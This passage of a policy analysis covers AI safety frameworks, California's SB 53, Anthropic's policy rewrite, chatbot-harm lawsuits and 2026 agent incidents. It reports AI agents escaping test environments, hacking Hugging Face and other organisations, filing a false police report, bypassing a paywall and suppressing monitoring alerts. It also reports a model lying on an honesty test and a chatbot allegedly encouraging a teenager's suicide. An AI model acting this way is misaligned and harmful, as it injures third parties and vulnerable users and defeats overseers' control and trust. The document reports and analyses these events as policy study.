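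Anthropic's labels may not determine which of its promises California can enforce. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy meets that definition. Anthropic seems to have intended a footnote in version 3.0 to counter this argument, stating that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than in any statutory sense, and that it deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Even if the attorney general's argument fails, a broken voluntary promise could still support a consumer-protection claim or help prove negligence.

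### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main explanation is competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

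Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, although those tests do not show that the risk is high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it expected. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

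Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason for the change. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. The pressure arose because a single finding could halt a product, and evaluators with borderline results knew this.

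An episode from the same month shows how such pressure could build up. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Anthropic was not simply avoiding the subject, however, because on 10 February it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served part of the same purpose as that case would have.

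In the economic models, a company may avoid testing because the results could help someone sue it. Anthropic's rule created a similar incentive with no lawsuit involved. Making such a rule legally binding would strengthen the incentive, because a company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold and released it anyway would be breaking the law as well as its own commitment.

Anthropic did not cite legal exposure as a reason for dropping the pause, and there is no direct evidence that fear of liability led to the decision. The timing suggests a possible link, and the footnote shows that someone considered SB 53 while drafting. But Anthropic had already designated another document as its legal framework, so removing the pause from the voluntary policy did little to reduce its risk of a penalty. The exception for careless competitors also dates from October 2024. Competition is enough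 to explain the change.

Liability better explains the decision to keep the compliance framework separate and, if Gallagher is right, thin. This is an inference from the incentives, and proving it would require seeing the confidential advice of Anthropic's lawyers.

The law may also have influenced what Anthropic added. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the Risk Reports contain broadly what SB 53 and the European code expect companies to report to the authorities. A company that has to collect this information every few months can publish a version of it with little extra work. But Anthropic traces the idea to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the overlap may also exist because lawmakers copied what companies already did.

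### The debate over the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception in the footnote had always made its promise to do so conditional. In their view, Anthropic had three options: honour the promise and fall behind, retain it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last because they think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it won't honour. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

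They still see real drawbacks in dropping the promise to pause. Releasing a model in breach of it would have caused a scandal, and pausing would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will attract less attention. Many people had thought the old promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Other companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken them without adding anything in return.

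They list three options but leave out others that they mention elsewhere. Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. These would have burdened Anthropic far less than a pause. Version 3.0 deserves more criticism for omitting them than for dropping a pause that might never have happened.

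Gallagher is much harsher and considers the two documents together. She argues that Anthropic's enforceable framework is too vague to matter, while nobody can enforce its more detailed policy. If the most safety-conscious company responds to the law by minimising its commitments, she argues, the others will do the same. She adds that auditors would not help much, since they would probably find that Anthropic had complied with a framework "designed to be easy to pass". She proposes that companies no longer write the standards themselves, as in US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

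She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set best practices in law. That is a good reason not to write technical standards into a statute, but not a reason to let a company put its own considered practices in a document the statute doesn't cover.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, again tightening some parts and loosening others. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not committed to do so. Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But it now has to show the unredacted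 reports to only 200 or more employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with what it would have been without AI's help. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed but AI's help kept it constant, the test seemed to be met, because progress was twice as fast as it would have been without that help. In July, Anthropic ruled that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture a runaway acceleration and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect one. The explanation is sensible, but the change also makes Anthropic less likely to have to declare the threshold crossed.

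### Two incentives that pull in opposite directions

If a company can be penalized for breaking its own safety rules, it has a reason to follow them but also a reason to have fewer of them. At the time of a release, it can only follow or break the rules already in its framework, but it can remove rules when it next revises the framework.

Suppose a developer has promised to have outsiders test each model before release, and the delay costs it $30 million in sales. The maximum penalty of $1 million alone would not make it keep the promise. But if breaking the promise also carries an even chance of a legal finding against it that costs $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected cost is about $50 million, so the developer runs the tests. When it next revises its framework, it deletes the promise, because that saves $30 million on every future release and perhaps costs $5 million,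 once, in bad publicity.

In this example, the statute raises the penalty for breaching a commitment but does little to deter the company from deleting it. The main obstacle to deletion in SB 53 is that the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing because it requires the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

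How much safety is lost when a company deletes a promise depends on whether the company would have kept it. If it was never going to, as Williams and Freund suspected of the pause commitment, the deletion mainly makes the text more accurate. Safety is lost if staff would have followed the rule because it was written down. Anthropic, for example, says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to comply with its own policy, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025. No statute required it to do so. A legal regime that deterred companies from writing such rules would do harm.

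This example also shows why it is hard to credit the law when companies follow their frameworks, since they did so at least some of the time before any penalty existed. In March 2026, Anthropic published a new policy that gave employees more channels for reporting breaches of its rules. The timing is consistent with a response to SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, but Anthropic already had an anonymous channel under version 2.2 and said the new policy was partly meant to match version 3.0.

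Companies may also keep detailed promises because business customers ask about safety, researchers consider it when choosing where to work, and a jury may look more favorably on a company that adopted a strict rule than on one that had none. These reasons explain why no large developer has reduced its framework to a single page. They also help explain why Anthropic uses two documents, since a voluntary policy brings most of the goodwill without the legal risk under the statute.

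### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and depended on how a developer's safety framework was interpreted. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and classified it as a precaution.

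OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with that rating, including protections against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their work or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and therefore broke the law. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

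OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the new model's safety report. The extra protections applied only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

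The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither admitted a breach nor updated the text before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the affair especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

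OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that loses track of a task after a few minutes has little opportunity to sabotage anything. But that is a reason to rewrite the rule. OpenAI could have done so lawfully before the release by amending the framework and explaining why, but it instead explained the rule in a document about one product.

If the case went to court, OpenAI could face separate charges under SB 53 for failing to follow its framework and for falsely claiming to comply with it. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect it from the second charge even if it had misread the framework, but not from the first. The judge would then have to interpret the framework, which resembles both a contract and a penal law because it is backed by state penalties. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they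 tend to read an unclear penal law in favour of the defendant.

The answer would affect how every developer drafts its framework. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after a release, vague wording is almost as useful to it as deleting the rule, and attracts less criticism. Its lawyers have a reason to write clearly if courts hold ambiguity against the company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy would decide the meaning of any unintentionally ambiguous passage.

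The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for models it uses internally.

The episode contains evidence of both incentives. OpenAI gave a model a stricter rating than its evidence required, as a company that takes its framework seriously would. It then interpreted the consequences of that rating narrowly. A precautionary rating does little to constrain a company that can decide afterwards which safeguards come with it.

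Other developers have also read their frameworks narrowly, in one case before SB 53. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had also run additional ones.

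Gallagher selected these cases to support an argument, and she reports no official finding against either company. Still, the xAI case is instructive because the limit was a number. Since 71.9 is clearly above 50, the company had to argue that the rule did not cover the model at all. It would not have needed that argument if its framework had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

### Vague wording and unseen conduct

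Most frameworks rely more on words like "acceptable" than on numbers. A December 2025 study scored the text of developers' frameworks against criteria for good risk management. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A measurable tolerance might be a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping to cause a mass-casualty attack. The developers instead used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

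Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks focused on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The researchers also found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped. These findings are consistent with the economists' prediction that developers will do more about dangers the industry already recognises than about new ones, although the study was not designed to test that prediction.

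The researchers scored frameworks written before SB 53 took effect, so the vagueness they found cannot be a response to its penalties. Scientific uncertainty explains some of it, since nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. The scores are more useful as a baseline. If developers' 2027 frameworks scored lower on measurable promises but higher on the topics the statutes list, using the same criteria, that would be good evidence that framework duties lead companies to cover more subjects and commit to less on each.

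Even then, the scores would measure only what the documents say. A company can delete a rule and still follow it, or keep a rule and ignore it. Adding a rule doesn't prove much either. xAI added a numerical limit that looked like one of the strictest rules in any framework, then released a model that exceeded it a week later.

The text of a safety framework helps outsiders judge a developer's conduct mainly when an outside event allows a comparison. Critics could make the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation because OpenAI had published a framework, a risk rating for the model and a list of the safeguards it used, which they could compare. Internal use rarely produces such public records. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its voluntary policy. That review covers only whether the company carried out its procedures, so reviewers could confirm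 that Anthropic produced a Risk Report on time without examining whether the report changed any decision about a model.

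## Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users and the safeguards that followed

If liability changes what AI developers do, the effect should appear first in the safeguards they adopt after lawsuits over harm to chatbot users. In the economic models, liability works best where the company can pay and the victim can trace the harm. The death of a chatbot user usually meets both conditions, because a large company can pay the damages and the conversations leave a transcript. The safeguards are also easier to study than a framework's influence on a release, since companies announce them on specific dates and anyone with an account can try them.

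### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, he had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they allege that GPT-4o gave their son detailed information about suicide methods and encouraged him. They claim strict product liability and negligence, arguing that OpenAI designed the model badly and failed to warn of its dangers, and they also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

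Much of the case concerns OpenAI's internal rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec. The parents allege that OpenAI rushed these rules and gave ChatGPT conflicting instructions, requiring it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume the user's best intentions, and forbidding it to ask what the user meant. They also allege that ChatGPT had to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright but only had to take extra care with requests about suicide.

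Some of the family's best evidence came from OpenAI's own safety work. They say its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They also cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. The family would have had less to cite if OpenAI had not checked messages for self-harm or tested the model in longer conversations.

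This is the incentive against testing that Ramakrishnan describes, but OpenAI kept testing. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. But the incentive should be weak here, because the danger was getting wide attention after the lawsuit and a failure to test for it would have been hard to defend.

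### What the family asked for and what OpenAI introduced

The parents asked the court for eight orders as well as damages. On the day they sued, OpenAI first promised parental controls, saying only that they would come "soon" (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). A week later, it said they would arrive within a month (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). On 16 September, Altman announced stricter rules for teenagers (*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, 2025), and OpenAI described software that would estimate a user's age (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025). OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

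| The family's demand | What OpenAI had announced by the end of September 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | A plan to estimate ages, treat doubtful cases as under 18 and sometimes ask for identification | 16 September |
| Parental consent and parental controls | Optional controls, which work once parent and teenager link their accounts | 29 September |
| Automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm | No automatic end; a plan to pass distressed users to a model that follows safety rules more reliably | 2 September |
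| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to parents with linked accounts, after a human review, unless the parents opt out | 29 September |
| Refusals that users cannot get around | A plan to stop ChatGPT discussing suicide with teenagers, even in fiction | 16 September |
| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | No such warning; reminders to take a break in long sessions | 4 August, before the suit |
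| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | A web page of advice for parents | 29 September |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | No audits; a council of experts to advise the company | Under way before the suit |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the demands that an adjustable feature could satisfy. It kept control of the details and gave no outsider the right to inspect the result. It also acknowledged that determined users could get around its safeguards.

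### Whether the lawsuit caused the changes

Thubron writes that OpenAI introduced several changes as a result of the lawsuit. But OpenAI says it began building tools for families earlier in 2025, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promises to keep improving the technology "independent of any litigation".

The record supports part of OpenAI's account. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced the break reminders, work with more than 90 physicians and an advisory group on mental health, but it did not mention parental controls. The suit therefore did not start the mental-health work, but it may explain why OpenAI set a launch date for the controls. On 26 August OpenAI acknowledged that it had planned to publish more after its next major update and was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The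 cases therefore brought the announcement forward, though the lawsuit itself may not have.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also pressed OpenAI over safety. They had spent months reviewing its plan to restructure its business, which they could have delayed or perhaps stopped. They met senior members of its legal team in the first week of September and sent a letter on the 4th calling the recent deaths "unacceptable", according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wanted a response within days or weeks but did not prescribe one, telling the paper, "We leave it to them for the how." OpenAI later credited both officials with helping to inform its parental controls.

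The officials' approval mattered far more to OpenAI than the likely damages did. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* puts the company's value at $500 billion. A judgment of $50 million, which would be very large for one death, is 0.01 per cent of that. But the officials' pressure was partly an effect of the family's lawsuit, which had brought the facts to their attention and which they cited in their letter.

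Chatbot companies also faced pressure from legislators and reporters. In September Bonta backed a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as Mondaq reports. Newsom vetoed it in October but signed a milder law, SB 243. In August reporters had revealed that Meta's chatbots held "flirty" conversations with children. Meta then said it would block discussions of self-harm with teenagers, according to NTD's *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls to ChatGPT Following Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Bad publicity and political attention can apparently lead to a similar safeguard without a lawsuit like the Raines'.

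OpenAI's change of policy on contacting the authorities is harder to explain by earlier plans. On 26 August the company said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September Altman said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The Raines had not asked for this. A reversal within three weeks is good evidence that outside pressure changed the policy, but the attorneys general sent their letter between the two statements, so it is impossible to tell from the dates whether the change was due to the letter, the lawsuit or both.

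### Character.AI

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, is a useful comparison with OpenAI because families sued it earlier and it had no restructuring for officials to approve. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who she said had become obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. More families then sued. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI therefore had a competitor's example to copy as well as a lawsuit of its own.

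In October 2025 Character.AI went much further and announced that it would bar anyone under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting in late November. This is stronger evidence of a real response than a settings page, because the company gave up part of its business. Liability was again only one of the pressures. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators.

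In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle with Garcia and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlement did not resolve whether Character.AI was liable. Character.AI's restriction on teenagers resembles DuPont's withdrawal from medical implants because it removes the legal risk along with whatever good the product did for those users.

### When to report a user to the police

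The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern what a chatbot company owes to people who may never have used its product. According to the Canadian authorities, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in February 2026, then killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for, in the words of one lawsuit, "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. The company says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

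Families of seven victims sued in April 2026. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports that thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that public relations staff under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overruled them.

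Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that politics or public relations played any role. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is the better place to hear them. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

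If the case reaches discovery, emails from June 2025 could settle who made the decision. That would be unusually good evidence on whether the people who assess a danger can act on their own judgement, which matters for every safety framework.

OpenAI's published policy became firmer. In August 2025 it said that it "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers concluded that a user was about to seriously injure someone else. In April 2026, after the first suits, it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" where conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The suits probably did not cause this change, because Canadian ministers had demanded an explanation in February and OpenAI had promised them changes to its referral rules before the families of the seven victims sued.

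American law generally does not require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976) for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person, and the families probably need a court to recognise a similar exception for chatbot companies. If one does, companies will have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, because a mistaken report would rarely do the company much harm, even though it could bring armed police to the home of someone who was only writing a thriller.

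### The defences

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In its response of 25 November 2025, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). His history does not rule out liability, because his parents only have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death.

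OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. This part of the defence looks weaker, because manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI had built software to detect this kind. California also lets minors back out of most contracts. If courts did accept the defence, companies could use defensive documentation to reduce their liability, by adding prohibitions to terms that few users read.

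OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, though it may not cover answers that ChatGPT generates. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her ruling.

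These rulings affect which safeguards companies build. A design claim depends on whether the company could have made the product safer, so features such as alerts to parents are directly relevant. OpenAI introduced its controls even though the Raines' lawyers can use them to argue that the company could have had them ready before Adam died. California's rule against using later repairs as evidence does not cover strict liability claims.

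### The state suits and the social-media cases

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. It is too early to trace any change in OpenAI's policy to the October suits.

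The states treat some of OpenAI's safety measures as part of the deception they allege, including the age rating on its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads, in full, "Not so", and the complaint's first footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. These suits give companies good reason to check that their safeguards work, and also to say less about them.

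Recent cases over social media have made such suits more threatening. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it punitive damages. In August Meta settled claims over teenagers' use of its services. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement encouraged the attorneys general who sued OpenAI, since many of their claims are similar to those against Meta.

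The sums are still small for a company of OpenAI's size. NPR counted more than 40 lawsuits over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT, before the 30 from Tumbler Ridge were filed. If 70 lawsuits each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $420 million, less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's value in late 2025. The larger risk comes from claims not yet filed. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and one successful trial would show other families and their lawyers what a case is worth. States can also seek penalties for each violation and orders requiring changes to the product.

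Chatbot cases may be easier to win than social-media cases, because the company's own model wrote the words and a transcript records them. It is much harder to trace a teenager's depression to years of scrolling. But no verdict against OpenAI has yet tested this, and the courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure, such as combining many of the California cases. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, sue OpenAI separately from his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

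### Little effect on the frameworks for severe risk

Almost all of these changes concern how chatbots treat their users. OpenAI did not present parental controls as part of its Preparedness Framework, under which it had stopped tracking persuasion four months before the Raines sued. SB 53 gave OpenAI no reason to reconsider, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale harm from a single incident and would exclude even a hundred separate suicides.

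Within days of the Raine suit, Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 1047 or SB 53 mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He wrote that researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help make a biological weapon than for deciding how it should respond to a troubled teenager. Ball is generally wary of tort law, but he thought it was working as designed here because the suit had exposed a real harm that regulators had overlooked. The same argument suggests that lawsuits will do little to prevent catastrophes, because no one can sue over a catastrophe until it has happened.

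Two changes were more closely tied to decisions about releasing models. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The same month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt a release. That power also covers severe risks, but OpenAI accepted the conditions because it needed the officials' consent. A family suing for damages could not have demanded them.

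The October 2026 suits overlap more with the subjects the frameworks cover. The states also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Safeguards that may protect the company more than the user

Referring a suicidal user to a hotline is easy and leaves a record. OpenAI can cite its count of more than 100 referrals in court as evidence of care, much as a doctor can cite an extra scan. The Raines allege that such messages gave a false impression of safety while ChatGPT went on discussing suicide with their son. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT may give the hotline's number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules. Referrals still help users who call, and SB 243 has required companion chatbots to provide them since January 2026.

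Refusing to discuss suicide can also harm users. Under Altman's rules for teenagers, ChatGPT will not discuss it even in creative writing, so a seventeen-year-old may get no help writing about a friend's suicide. OpenAI relaxed some of its wider mental-health restrictions about a month after introducing them, according to Thubron, and Altman said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no mental-health problems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a plaintiff in another case wants a court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy. That might protect people whose delusions it feeds, but others may have nobody else to talk to late at night.

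Even the Raines' demand that certain conversations end automatically could work this way. Ending a conversation would stop the model from saying anything worse, which protects both the company and the user, but it could also leave a suicidal teenager alone at the most dangerous moment. Whether automatic endings save lives is a clinical question, and a court would be answering it using the facts of one death.

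A company would have to find out what happens to users to show that a safeguard helps them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measures the chatbot's responses instead. It reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's desired behaviour dropped by 65 to 80 per cent after the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts. This is a real effort to change the product, which a company interested only in its legal defence could have skipped. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and the figure does not measure how often an alert reached a parent in time, or how often one exposed a teenager to a parent who was part of the problem.

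A lawsuit filed in October 2026 may provide some of that evidence. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched its alerts. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody told them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). LBCI does not report whether they had linked their account to his, which the alerts require. If they had, the alert system failed. Otherwise, it could not have alerted them, although Altman had said in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any suicidal user under 18.

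## The 2026 agent incidents and the enforcement actions that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an experiment. The break-in is much closer to the dangers that safety frameworks cover than the chatbot cases, which arose from a product on sale to the public. By mid-November, it had led to two lawsuits over how developers test their models.

### From the July attack to the November lawsuits

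According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

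On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed in November, lists several more incidents. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

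The table sets the developers' main disclosures and changes beside the legal action of the same months.

| 2026 | Investigations and lawsuits | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42 state attorneys general subpoena OpenAI over its business practices and effect on users | |
| July | | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| August | | OpenAI pauses some training, says it will rewrite its safety rules and publishes a technical report; Anthropic halts external cybersecurity tests and pauses riskier training |
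| September | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena; a federal official confirms an inquiry into the industry | OpenAI makes a proposal on safety cases, pauses more work after another escape and shelves a planned release |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI, mainly over chatbots | OpenAI reports that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts |
| November | Nonprofits sue five developers on the 12th; California sues OpenAI on the 16th | OpenAI publishes research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise |

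OpenAI detailed its August pause in a September post, *Path to Astra*. It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its network controls. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic described its own pauses, which lasted several weeks, in a post on 31 August.

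OpenAI also promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly, as the Los Angeles Times reports.

### Whether the threat of liability prompted the changes

The November suits can't have caused measures that the developers took in August and September, but the prospect of such suits might have. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, 42 state attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the subpoena covered company policies and deep learning models as well as advertising and the treatment of minors. The coalition had also written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, warning that developers might be accountable for what their products generate.

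The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first offence under that ban, but its orders usually last twenty years, and a company that breaks one can face heavy penalties.

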